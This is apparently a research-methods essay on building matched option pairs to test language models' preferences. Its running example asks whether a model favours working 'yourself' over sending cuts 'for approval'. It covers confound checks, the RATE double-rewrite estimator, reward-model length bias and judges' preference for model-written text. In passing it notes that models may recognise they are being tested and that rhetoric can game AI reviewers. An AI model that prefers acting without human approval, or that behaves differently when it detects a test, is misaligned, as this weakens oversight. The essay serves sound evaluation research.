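
Filling a slot in a fixed sentence gives the tightest control over how two options differ. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) used this method to write pairs for building steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's internal states to push its output towards a concept. For each of eight concepts, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed 100 subjects, and the researchers put each one into the template "a {subject} is {pole}"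 to make pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Gemini wrote only the subject, which is the same in both sentences, so it could not make one sentence more eloquent than the other.

Templates make the items less realistic. Nobody assigns work in the form "Final decision: yours", and a target model may recognise that it is being tested. A less obvious problem is that the fixed words repeat in every pair. A hundred subjects give a hundred pairs but only one contrast between "happy" and "sad". If one word is more common or more pleasant, that favours the same side of every pair, and adding subjects can't average it out. Even these templates aren't perfectly matched, since "far away" has one more word than "nearby".

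A longer slot allows more variety, but also more unintended differences between the two options. For one of the datasets in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used the frame "The goal is to …" and had a model classify each goal as short-term or long-term. One pair was "cook a warm dinner for the family" and "become a top chef in the city". Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the pairs in batches of 20, and people checked each batch. The researchers kept every prompt to exactly 34 tokens and banned words such as "daily" and "years". The long-term goals are still mostly about mastering a craft, building something up or completing a huge collection, and the researchers acknowledge that the dataset entangles time with the vocabulary of achievement.

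Editing one clause is a compromise. Both options share the rest of a natural sentence, and the contrast can take a different form in each item, such as "for approval" against "for information" in one and "who signs them off" against "who files them" in another. But it is hard to keep the edit small. For their image pairs, Zeng and colleagues asked an editing model to change one attribute and preserve everything else exactly. They inspected every pair and had to redo fewer than 5%. But their instruction for "chaotic" called for clutter, scattered and overturned objects, and a crowded, frantic scene. A writing model told to make a task "more autonomous" may likewise add "final", "yourself" and a confident tone together. Some of these changes can be corrected later, for instance by rewriting both options.

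Free writing produces the most natural tasks but gives the least control over how the two options differ. In the bottom row of the table, one text offers the reader ownership in flattering terms, and the other introduces a colleague called Dana. A target model might choose the first because of the responsibility, the flattery or the absence of Dana.

Clause edits seem to be the best main set for most preference tests. A smaller number of free texts can then show whether the result holds in natural prose, and a few templates can show whether it holds under strict control. If the lead for "yourself" appears only in the free texts, style is the more likely cause. If it is missing only from the templates, the contrast may have been too faint or too artificial to affect the model's choices.

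### The four checks in the temporal-preference study

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also built two larger datasets, and these are closer to a preference test. Each item offers a short-term and a long-term option. In 500 items the options mention time openly, as in "Products we can ship this quarter" against "Technologies that matter in 20 years". In another 500 they only imply it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the candidate pairs, and then Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored every pair from 1 to 5 on four checks. The event-budget pair shows what each one should catch:

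| Check | What the two options should have | The event-budget pair |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical confounds | No giveaway words in the implied set, and equally complex vocabulary | "Yourself" and "final" occur on one side only |
| Surface form | The same length in characters and the same grammatical structure | The endings have 28 and 35 characters |
| Semantic confounds | Equal formality, hedging, specificity and sentiment | "Final" sounds decisive and "proposed" sounds tentative |
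| Content validity | One clear difference, on the intended dimension | Sending the cuts is an extra step, so the amount of work differs too |

The pair does badly on all four. The version that ends "for information" or "for approval" does much better, because the planner sends the cuts to the manager either way, so the work is the same and only one word changes. However, the contrast is weaker. The target model may barely detect it, and a choice rate near one half would then be hard to interpret.

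Rios-Sialer and colleagues revised or discarded pairs with an average score below 3.5. If they averaged over the four checks, a pair that scored 5, 5, 5 and 1 would pass with an average of 4.0 despite failing one check. A minimum score for each check would be safer, because a single confound is enough to explain a choice.

The options in one published example differ in more than one respect. The item asks where an organisation should focus, and offers "Firefighting and troubleshooting" or "Culture-building and capability development". Neither option mentions time, but the second is a third longer and sounds like a compliment, while the first sounds like a chore. A model could pick the second for its length or its flattering wording without caring about the long term.

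Rios-Sialer and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the internal states of their main target model to tell short-term from long-term options in the implied set. Accuracy reached 99.2% deep in the model, but it was already about 80% at the first layer, where a model has done little more than encode the words. Classifiers trained on shuffled labels stayed at 50%. Much of the contrast therefore seems detectable from the wording alone, even though two models had checked the options for this problem. The researchers acknowledge that no person validated the labels.

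### Checks that need no model

Length is the simplest confound to count. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) had GPT-4o write contrasting lists of words and dropped any pair of lists whose lengths differed by more than two tokens. A limit like this is useful but insufficient for preference items. If the "yourself" option is one token shorter in every pair, every pair passes even though the lengths always differ in the same direction. The researcher should therefore check the direction of the differences as well as their size.

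Suppose "yourself" is the shorter option in 80 of 100 pairs, and the target model has no preference about approval but picks the shorter text 60% of the time. It will choose "yourself" at a rate of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. If "yourself" were shorter in 50 pairs and longer in the other 50, the rate would be 0.50. Balancing the set in this way is often easier than matching every pair exactly, and it leaves the wording more natural.

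Word frequency can be checked the same way. The researcher looks up each word's frequency in a large collection of text, averages the log frequencies for each option, and checks whether the words on one side are regularly more common. Hu and colleagues estimated word frequencies from a million web documents. The researcher can also use counts to compare punctuation, sentence length and forms of address such as "you".

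A researcher can test all these surface features together by training a classifier, a simple statistical model, to guess from them alone which option is the one without approval. Each pair's two options must stay together, in either the training or the test data. Rios-Sialer and colleagues split theirs this way because a classifier can otherwise exploit the text that the two options share. Accuracy near 50% on the test pairs means that these features don't reveal the target attribute, though features the researcher left out still might.

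The classifier should see preference items without the words that express the attribute, such as "approval", to test whether the remaining text still reveals it. With those words included, the classifier will nearly always succeed. *From Stories to Features* (2026) scored matched stories for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts using only word counts. In the median case, a random story from one side outscored a random story from the other with probability 0.986. This isn't a problem in itself, because a story about courage has to use different words from one about cowardice. Masking the most distinctive words in ten of the pairs left the direction that represented the concept inside the model mostly intact.

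If it does, the target model may have used the same cue, which the researcher can check by splitting the items by that cue. In the example above, the model chose "yourself" in 60% of the pairs where it was shorter and 40% of those where it was longer, which suggests that the model was responding to length rather than expressing a preference about approval.

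## Correcting for changes the writing model makes unasked

Splitting the items by a cue works only for cues that somebody thought to measure, and a writing model may introduce others.

A common way to get two closely matched options is to give the writing model one text and tell it to change the target attribute and nothing else. Models only partly obey the instruction to leave everything else alone. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, had GPT-4o rewrite film reviews to change whether they started with a vowel. One review opened "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", and the rewrite began "Great to see some of my favorite stars", with every typo corrected. In another review, "My girlfriend" became "An ex-girlfriend", which starts with a vowel but also changes the story.

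The changes in longer texts can be much larger. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. Even when told to make only minimal edits, the models used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns, while the students' own revisions typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models had also received an expert's advice on each essay, so some of these changes may have been requested. But the emotional tone shifted even further without the advice. One student had concluded that the benefits of self-driving cars do not outweigh the drawbacks, and a model asked to edit only the grammar changed this to the drawbacks not outweighing the benefits.

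Stricter instructions reduce the changes a model makes unasked. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted small bugs in 400 programs, so they knew the smallest possible repair for each. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible cut needless changes by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131 on a scale where 0 is the smallest repair, but did not eliminate them. The result may differ for prose, but code allows an exact count of unnecessary edits.

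Researchers therefore add checks. The editing model in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) must leave even awkward phrasing alone, and may declare an edit impossible. Claude Sonnet judges each rewrite, Claude Opus gets one attempt to correct a failure, and the researchers discard whatever fails again. According to the mathematical analysis in *VoirDire* (2026), such checks needn't catch every error, provided that the remaining errors have a small effect compared with the intended change. This condition is hard to meet in a preference test, because the preference itself may be slight.

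### The error a flawed rewrite adds

Reber and colleagues developed their correction for reward models, which score a language model's answers, often to guide its training. The same reasoning applies to any score R(y) for a text y, including how strongly a target model favours an option. For each text, imagine two perfect versions that are identical except that y(1) has the target attribute and y(0) lacks it. The researcher wants the average difference between their scores:

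effect = average of [R(y(1)) − R(y(0))]

In practice only one version exists, and a rewrite has to stand in for the other. Let Re(y, w) be the writing model's attempt at a version with the attribute (w = 1) or without it (w = 0). The error in its score is

ε_w = R(Re(y, w)) − R(y(w))

Nobody can calculate this error directly, because doing so would require the perfect version.

Comparing an original with a single rewrite includes the rewriting error in the result. If the original has the attribute, R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)) equals the true difference minus the error ε₀. If the original lacks it, R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y) equals the true difference plus the error ε₁. A writing model that always raises the score by tidying the text will therefore make the attribute look worse than it is in the first case and better in the second. These errors cancel in the overall average only if the two cases contribute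 equally to it. If a researcher starts every item from the approval option, the errors all fall in the same direction and don't cancel.

Skipping the rewrites doesn't solve the problem, because texts that happen to have the attribute may differ in many other ways from texts that lack it. Reber and colleagues call comparing the average scores of these two groups the naive method.

### Rewriting the text back

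Their own method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), uses a second rewrite:

1. Ask the writing model to switch the attribute and change nothing else.
2. Give it the result and ask it to switch the attribute back.
3. Score both rewrites and subtract, leaving the original out of the comparison.
4. Average the differences over all the texts.

For an original with the attribute, the difference is

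R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

and for an original without it,

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The version with the attribute always comes first in the subtraction. Each group of originals has its own average, and the overall estimate weights the two averages by group size. The group averages are worth reporting separately because an attribute may matter more in some kinds of text than in others.

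The review with the typos shows what the second rewrite achieves. Here the attribute is starting with a vowel:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | None | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | None | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if the reward model strongly penalized opening vowels. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. The original scored lower because of its typos, which neither rewrite contains.

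In the other review, the second rewrite began "My ex-girlfriend". The writing model had not restored the original meaning, but both rewrites contained the same mistake, so the comparison was still fair. The rewrites scored −5.2 and −5.1.

### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues divide the features of a text into three groups: the target attribute W, features Z that the writing model never alters (such as the topic), and features ξ that it may alter (such as spelling). They make two assumptions.

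- Off-target changes do not depend on the direction of rewriting. Whichever way the writing model switches W, the new ξ comes from the same distribution. The writing model doesn't have to make the same change every time, but it can't be more likely to make it in one direction than in the other.
- The effect of those changes on the score is additive, so that R = g(W, Z) + h(ξ). A corrected typo is then worth the same whether or not the text has the target attribute.

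Let v be the value of ξ in the original, and let μ be the average of h(ξ) after a rewrite. If the original has the attribute, comparing it with one rewrite gives on average

[g(1, Z) + h(v)] − [g(0, Z) + μ] = g(1, Z) − g(0, Z) + [h(v) − μ]

The last bracket is the bias. In the vowel example it accounts for the whole −2.0. Comparing the two rewrites gives

[g(1, Z) + μ] − [g(0, Z) + μ] = g(1, Z) − g(0, Z)

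This is the true difference, since perfect versions of a text would share the same ξ. Individual rewrites may still differ from each other in ξ, but those differences average out over many texts. Reber and colleagues prove that under these assumptions, with bounded scores and independently sampled texts, the estimate is right on average and its random error shrinks with the square root of the number of texts. They present the theorem only as proof that the method can work. It doesn't show that the assumptions hold for a particular attribute and writing model.

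### What the experiments found

Reber and colleagues tested RATE by measuring how starting a film review with a vowel affects a reward model's score. They had good reason to expect almost no effect. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, and as they added more, the naive method and the single rewrite both gave increasingly negative estimates, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

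A second experiment measured the effect of length on a classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative. The share of long reviews was raised in steps from 50% to 100% among the positive reviews and lowered correspondingly among the negative ones. The naive estimate rose as length and positivity became more correlated. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards and RATE's did not. A third experiment measured the effect of helpfulness on a reward model's scores, which should be real, while varying how often helpful answers were also complex. RATE's estimate was again much steadier than the naive one. Because nobody knew the true effect, this result shows that RATE's estimate was stable but not that it was accurate.

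The typo experiment was a favourable test for RATE. GPT-4o corrects spelling in whichever direction it switches the first letter, and once it has corrected a typo, the second pass has nothing left to correct. Both assumptions about the writing model's changes therefore hold almost by design. The experiment gives good evidence that RATE removes errors of this kind, but little evidence about errors that depend on the direction of the switch.

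Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models. Its estimated effects were much smaller than the naive method's for length, complexity and helpfulness, and larger for sentiment. They concluded that reward models' well-known "length bias", a tendency to score longer answers higher regardless of quality, may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. One of the reward models was designed to reduce such biases in another, and by RATE's estimate it reduced length bias less than it had appeared to.

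Later evidence suggests that "mainly an artefact" is too strong. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used RATE's double rewrites to build the pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, and still found a 60.1% preference for verbose answers among reward models and language models acting as judges. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists studies from 2020 to 2026 in which reward models' scores tracked length independently of quality.

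Part of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "longer". Bharadwaj and colleagues wanted answers padded with redundant phrases. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make an answer longer and change nothing else, which is strictly impossible, and some of its longer versions added explanation. The wording of the rewriting instruction partly defines the attribute, so "make this task more autonomous" and "remove the approval step" could produce different results from the same starting texts.

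### When the changes depend on the direction

To use RATE in a preference test, the researcher shows the target model the two rewrites as the two options. Reber and colleagues note that their results extend to scores that compare two texts, and Bharadwaj and colleagues used such pairs with model judges. For the event budget, the process might go like this:

- Original: "Plan the event budget and send the proposed cuts for approval"
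- First rewrite: "Plan the event budget and make the final cuts independently"
- Second rewrite: "Plan the event budget and submit the final cuts for approval"

The target model chooses between the two rewrites. "Final" now appears in both, and the tentative "proposed" has gone.

But suppose the first rewrite is "Plan the event budget and push the cuts through before anyone can object". A writing model asked for the less cautious option may add menace of this sort, and when asked to restore the approval step it may take the menace out again. The first assumption then fails. Let μ₁ be the average contribution of off-target changes when the writing model adds the attribute, and μ₀ when it removes it. Whichever option the researcher starts from, RATE now gives

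true effect + (μ₁ − μ₀)

If the true preference for working without approval is 1.30 in log-odds (a choice rate of 0.79) and menace lowers the log-odds by 1.00, RATE would give 0.30 (a choice rate of 0.57). A larger sample would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

An easy check is to see whether an off-target change survives the second rewrite. If it does, it is present in both options and will tend to cancel. If it disappears along with the attribute, as the menace does here, it probably depends on the direction of the rewrite.

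There is some evidence that the two directions are unequal in practice. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, had GPT-5-mini add a behaviour to one answer in a pair and remove it from the other, for 50 pairs of answers. Two judge models scored each rewrite from 1 to 10 for making the intended change and preserving everything else:

| Judge | Plain instruction: adding | Plain instruction: removing | Guided by evidence: adding | Guided by evidence: removing |
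|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 9.38 | 7.97 | 9.60 | 9.32 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 9.44 | 8.43 | 9.49 | 9.19 |

With a plain instruction, one judge scored removal 1.41 points worse and the other scored it 1.01 points worse. The gap shrank to about 0.3 when a model first confirmed that the behaviour distinguished the two answers and quoted the passages containing it, to show the editor where to make changes.

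One published example shows that removing a feature can change more than intended. The writing model added a direct answer to one response to "Why can cattle fly?" by putting "No—cattle cannot fly" in front of the otherwise unchanged text. When it removed the direct answer from the other response, it reorganised the text and also dropped the closing offer of further help.

RATE's first assumption requires off-target changes to be equal in both directions. The gap between these scores is a good reason not to take that for granted, but it doesn't prove that the assumption fails. Additions and removals started from different answers, all the judges were models, and a low score may mean that the editor didn't fully remove the behaviour. A difference in quality also doesn't show which way the errors shift a preference score. Asking the writing model to edit a named clause is an easy precaution.

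The number of rewrites can also matter. RATE's proof assumes that off-target features have the same distribution after two rewrites as after one. That is reasonable for typos, but a model that makes a text slightly grander on each pass will make the second rewrite grander than the first. Failing to restore the original doesn't in itself harm RATE, but damage that keeps building up does. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models by having each make an edit to a document and then undo it. GPT-4o, the model Reber and colleagues used, scored 45.6 after one such round and 29.6 after two, where 100 means a perfect restoration. The best model scored 96.8 and 93.5. Those were difficult edits to documents thousands of tokens long, so a single sentence should fare far better.

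If the second rewriting pass adds δ to the score, RATE gives the true effect plus δ for originals with the attribute and the true effect minus δ for originals without it. If half the items start from each option, δ cancels on average. Starting the same tasks from both options is better, because a difference between the two sets of results then suggests that changes accumulate from one pass to the next.

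The additivity assumption can't hold for choice rates near 0 or 1, where there is little room to move. A wording that adds 0.5 to the log-odds raises a rate of 0.50 to 0.62, but a rate of 0.95 only to 0.97. Even in log-odds, off-target changes may interact with the attribute. For example, a confident tone might make deciding alone more attractive and asking for approval less attractive. RATE would give both options the same tone but still count the tone's effect as part of the preference.

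### Writing both options from one neutral text

A simpler remedy is to start from a text that doesn't specify the attribute, such as "Plan the event budget and work out the cuts", and have the writing model produce each option from it in a separate request. Each option has then been rewritten once, so δ does not arise, and general tidying affects both. As in RATE, the comparison leaves out the starting text, so a general preference for model-written text shouldn't favour either option.

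Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, used this design to study how the style of a scientific paper affects reviews written by models. Two models rewrote 120 papers in opposite directions on six aspects of style, always from the same baseline, and five others scored the results (GPT-5.5 did both jobs). The average changes in overall score for two of the aspects show why both directions are necessary:

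| Aspect of style | One direction | The other direction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical language | More formal: +0.142 | Plainer: +0.034 | 0.108 |
| Contributions | More prominent: +0.192 | Less prominent: +0.049 | 0.143 |

The plainer version also scored higher than the original, which suggests that rewriting itself raised the scores a little. The difference between the formal and plainer versions is therefore a better estimate of the effect of formality than the formal version's full gain of 0.142 over the original.

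This design doesn't correct for menace or anything else that the writing model adds in only one direction. Those changes still contribute μ₁ − μ₀, just as in RATE. The design also doesn't control how strongly the writing model expresses each option. In ordinary reviews, emphasising a paper's evidence rather than playing it down made a difference of 0.298 when GPT-5.5 did the rewriting and 0.630 when Claude Opus 4.8 did, with the same instructions. A preference may look twice as strong with one writing model only because that model made the options differ more.

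A neutral starting text can be hard to find. If budgets normally need approval, a budget task implies approval even without mentioning it. The writing model then needs only a few words to write the option with approval, but has to contradict that expectation to write the one without, which is likely to make that version sound menacing. Some texts have no sensible version with the attribute. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, its version asked whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". A task with no decision in it, such as copying out a list, would likewise force the writing model to invent something to approve.

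Neither method works when the researcher needs to keep one option exactly as a person wrote it, because both replace it, but a placebo edit can help. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) measures how much a model's score falls when an edit hides the correct answer in a passage, then subtracts the fall caused by hiding a different piece of text. For the event budget, the writing model would produce one version that removes the approval step and another that rewords the sentence but keeps the step. The researcher would measure how strongly the target model favours each version over the original, in log-odds, and subtract the second result from the first. This removes the effect of ordinary rewording, but not the effect of any menace added when the approval step is removed, because nothing about keeping the step would lead the writing model to add menace to the other version.

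## Separating a preference for content from a taste for model-written text

Language models tend to favour text that language models wrote. If a test compares a model-written option with a human-written one, researchers can mistake this tendency for a preference about the task. Having a model rewrite both options, or write both from a neutral text, gives them the same kind of author.

### Shared style and one-sided style

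If both options share a style that adds equally to the appeal of each, the style doesn't affect which one the target model chooses. For example, if one model wrote both event-budget options in the same smooth prose, the target model may strongly favour such prose, but its choice between them still depends on who decides the cuts. In the same way, a typo corrected in both rewrites cancels out when RATE compares them.

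Now suppose the researcher takes the approval options from real managers' emails ("pls send me the cuts before you book anything") and has a model write the options for working without approval. In every item, the option for working without approval then has the smoother prose, so the score includes the full effect of the target model's taste for model-written text.

### How strongly models favour model-written text

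Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, measured the taste for model-written text directly. They had models choose between two descriptions of the same thing, one written by a person and one by a model. The descriptions covered 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The task was to recommend a product, pick a paper for a literature review or recommend a film to buy. Five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the model versions and made the choices, and they saw every pair in both orders.

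To keep the content equal, the researchers tried to give the writing model the facts without the human prose. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human description to a list of features, and the writing model worked from the list. For papers, the writing model received everything except the abstract. It was also given a word limit, because the models' abstracts were otherwise two or three times as long as the human ones. The film summaries were less well matched because the writing model received only the title and year. It had to recall the plot, so its summary could include different events from the human one on Wikipedia.

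Thirteen research assistants, six for each dataset, made the same choices for descriptions by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 without knowing who had written them. The table gives the share of choices that went to the model-written description, with the models' share also converted to log-odds:

| Writing model and subject | People | Models | Models, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, products | 36% | 89% | 2.09 |
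| GPT-4, papers | 61% | 78% | 1.27 |
| GPT-4, films | 58% | 70% | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5, products | 29% | 66% | 0.66 |
| GPT-3.5, papers | 49% | 60% | 0.41 |
| GPT-3.5, films | 57% | 56% | 0.24 |

For products, people usually chose the human-written description, while models usually chose the model-written one. With six assistants per dataset, a gap of about ten points could easily be noise, but one of 53 points is unlikely to be.

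The models' shares probably understate their taste for model-written text. Žatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from the published counts. In the 27 runs with a record of position, the model chose the same position both times on a median of 40% of items, and such items pull the average towards one half. Each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time, and Žatuchin detected no extra preference for a model's own text.

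In a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) pointed out that nobody had told the models who wrote each description, so they might have responded to regular features of style, not to the author's identity. Yu also suggested that the human descriptions, especially any by amateurs, might be less polished, so part of the bias might reflect a real difference in quality.

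Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that academics work hard on their abstracts. They had also counted a preference for model-written text as bias only to the extent that it was stronger in models than in people. They conceded more on identity, accepting that the result could be a "halo effect" in which a familiar style makes the thing described seem better.

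This dispute matters more for whether models treat human writers fairly than for a preference test, where style and quality are both confounds. If people had also chosen GPT-4's product descriptions 89% of the time, Laurito and colleagues would have found no bias, but a preference test with such descriptions on only one side would still be off by 2.09 in log-odds.

### Why models might favour it

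The best-known explanation for a model's taste for model-written text is that models favour text they can easily predict. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed this account to explain why models acting as judges favour their own answers. They used pairs of chatbot answers that people had already compared. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's.

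Wataoka and colleagues then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Of the six original judges for which they could calculate perplexity, four favoured the more predictable (lower-perplexity) answer more strongly than people did. For the same difference in perplexity, those four favoured their own answers about as much as other models' answers. A general preference for predictable text could therefore explain a judge's preference for its own answers, as well as the preference for GPT-4's product descriptions.

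Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, which had the strongest bias. The six judges were small, early models, although Llama 2 and Llama 3 models later showed the same tendency.

The account also depends on model-written text being more predictable than human text, which it usually is. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three models rewrote people's personal narratives. Measured with GPT-2, a small older model, the average perplexity fell from 22.8 to 17.7 with GPT-5.4, to 20.7 with Claude Sonnet and to 21.8 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

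*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) provides further support. People and a model judge rated 100 human-written and 100 model-written short stories on 11 qualities, without knowing who had written them. People rated the two sets differently on only two qualities. The model judge rated the model-written stories higher on all 11, and on six of those it gave every model-written story full marks. It gave lower scores to stories with higher perplexity, even when rating surprise.

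Other results suggest that predictability is only part of the explanation. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, studied judges choosing between answers in different languages. The correlation between the judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9–16% of the variation. For the same difference in perplexity, the judge M-Prometheus-14B favoured an English answer more when the other answer was in Chinese than when it was also in English.

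Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small models through several stages of training, both as writers of short stories and as judges of stories by the other family. Training made the stories 7–9% less surprising per token in one family and 24–25% less in the other, as measured by an untrained model from outside the family. It barely changed the judges' taste for predictable stories. For each judge, the researchers fitted

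p = a + b × (difference in surprise) + c × (difference in log length)

where p is the probability of choosing a story and surprise is the average negative log-probability per token. A negative b means that the judge favours the more predictable story. When the question was which story was better, the most negative b for any judge was −0.069, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to 0.03, and the judges in the other family had positive values.

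These figures allow a rough estimate of how much predictability could matter. GPT-5.4's rewrites lowered surprise by ln(22.8/17.7), or about 0.25. Multiplying this by 0.069 gives an effect of less than 2 percentage points, and even the far end of the interval gives only 4.5. The estimate combines different texts and models, and large judges may respond more steeply than small ones. Still, the effect would have to be far larger to produce the 53-point gap on products. Training did make the judges more sensitive to length, which Laurito and colleagues limited only for the abstracts.

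Laurito and colleagues also suggest that models may react against some signs of the writer's class, race or nationality in human prose. A preference for model-written text would then partly reflect the absence of those signs.

Rewriting experiments test the effect of style more directly. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared how often a model chose its own answers with how often a panel of other models chose them, and counted the excess as self-preference. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote both answers in a pair into the same style, either "attractive" or humorous:

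| Judge | Shared style | Excess before | Excess after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attractive | 18.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Attractive | 3.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Humorous | 8.4 points | 5.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | Humorous | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |

The excess fell by between 30% and 61%, so style seems to account for a good part of it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the content of the answers may explain the rest, though some of the original style may also have remained after the rewriting.

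Rewriting only one answer can increase self-preference. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), replacing words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but having the judge paraphrase the rival answer increased it. The researchers conclude that once the difference in style is gone, the judge favours the answer it agrees with. That is still a bias if the goal is a fair judge, but it is close to what a researcher wants to measure in a preference test, so it should remain after the styles have been matched. A researcher who restyles the items should therefore rewrite both options, using a model other than the target.

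No single cause explains the taste for model-written text, so matching two options on length or perplexity may leave much of it in place. It is safer to compare options from the same source.

### The leisure questions

Authorship is the main difficulty with the best-known finding in *AI Revealed Preferences*, that models prefer "leisure" questions, but it doesn't affect the whole study. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues offered models a shorter or longer version of the same task, such as converting 10 or 20 temperatures, and had them complete the one they chose. At the same output length, models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks like this than for creative ones like writing metaphors. Both versions had the same wording apart from the quantity and the items, so a taste for model-written text can't explain the difference. A third experiment took all its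 tasks from GDPval, an existing benchmark of professional work, so it didn't compare human-written tasks with tasks a model wrote for the experiment.

The leisure result comes from the experiment with 200 questions in ten categories of 20. Wang and colleagues numbered the questions in each category and compared only those with the same number, which gives 45 pairs for each number and 900 in total. Of these, 180 compared a model-written leisure question with a human-written question from another category. The other 720 compared two human-written questions, so the finding that models would rather explain a concept than make an ethical judgement is based on human-written questions.

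Wang and colleagues made the leisure questions by asking each of the 20 models to write 20 essays on any topic. A model labelled 84% of the essays "contemplative", and memory and attention were the most common themes. Llama 3.3 70B then read an essay and wrote a question that could have prompted it.

Wang and colleagues tried to make these questions look human. They told Llama that the question must sound like something a real person had typed, and gave it eight real Quora questions as examples. They set the length, grammar, capitalisation and structure at random, and banned semicolons and anything resembling an essay assignment. One essay about the "hidden complexity" of fungi led to an all-lower-case question about "what's so special about fungi" and "all this cool stuff" that scientists were discovering.

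By contrast, the person who selected the human questions rejected any with bad grammar, unclear phrasing or a very specialised subject. Wang and colleagues also found that models prefer well-written questions, so the rough style of the leisure questions should, if anything, have made models less likely to choose them. This supports Wang and colleagues' interpretation.

But casual spelling imitates only the surface of human writing. The content and framing of the questions still came from Llama, and the fungi question is cheerful, broad and easy to answer at length. Wang and colleagues don't report whether people or models could tell these questions from real ones.

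The appendices also contain no control for authorship. A separate analysis estimated the effects of 15 features, including grammar, quality and how sophisticated the asker seemed, but not who wrote the question. Wang and colleagues generated another 260 questions for that analysis, which could have supplied model-written questions on ordinary subjects, but they used none of them in the final set. That set consisted of 494 questions from Quora and the same 20 leisure questions. The popularity of those 20 may also have raised the estimated effect of any feature common among them, which Wang and colleagues could check by repeating the analysis without them.

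Their stated limitations are related to this problem but don't mention it directly. Besides the general warning about features that correlate with their labels, they note that the leisure questions came from the 20 tested models and may not carry over to other families. They also had no versions of the models from before the later stages of training, no human baseline and no questions in other languages. They add that the models may have detected that they were being tested.

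Without a control, the result shows only that these 20 models nearly always favoured these 20 questions over the 180 from Quora. It doesn't show that subject matter was the reason, because authorship changes along with subject matter in every pair that includes a leisure question. No statistical analysis of the 900 pairs can separate their effects.

A taste for model-written text might explain much of leisure's lead or very little of it. Leisure often led by hundreds of Elo points, and the effects in Laurito and colleagues' experiments, converted to the same scale, range from about 42 to 363 points. However, their product descriptions and summaries were longer than a typical Quora question, which gave style more room to influence choices.

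Models' liking for explaining ideas has some support that doesn't depend on who wrote the questions. The next favourite categories after the leisure questions were concept explanation and troubleshooting, both made up of human-written questions, and the fungi question could almost pass for a request to explain a concept. The further claim that models prefer the subjects they turn to when left free depends on the leisure questions' lead over these categories, which authorship might explain.

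### Crossing content with authorship

The remedy is to have both people and models write both kinds of content. For the event budget, this gives four cells:

| Author | Without approval | With approval |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Do the budget for the summer party and cut whatever you think needs cutting | Do the budget for the summer party and run any cuts past me first |
| Model | Plan the event budget and make the final cuts yourself | Plan the event budget and send the proposed cuts for approval |

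Suppose that working without approval adds 0.4 to the log-odds of a choice, that model authorship adds 1.0, and that the two effects simply add up. These are invented numbers, though the second is within the range that Laurito and colleagues found. The possible comparisons then give these results:

| First option | Second option | Log-odds | Choice rate for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without approval, by a model | With approval, by a person | 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 | 0.80 |
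| Without approval, by a person | With approval, by a person | 0.4 | 0.60 |
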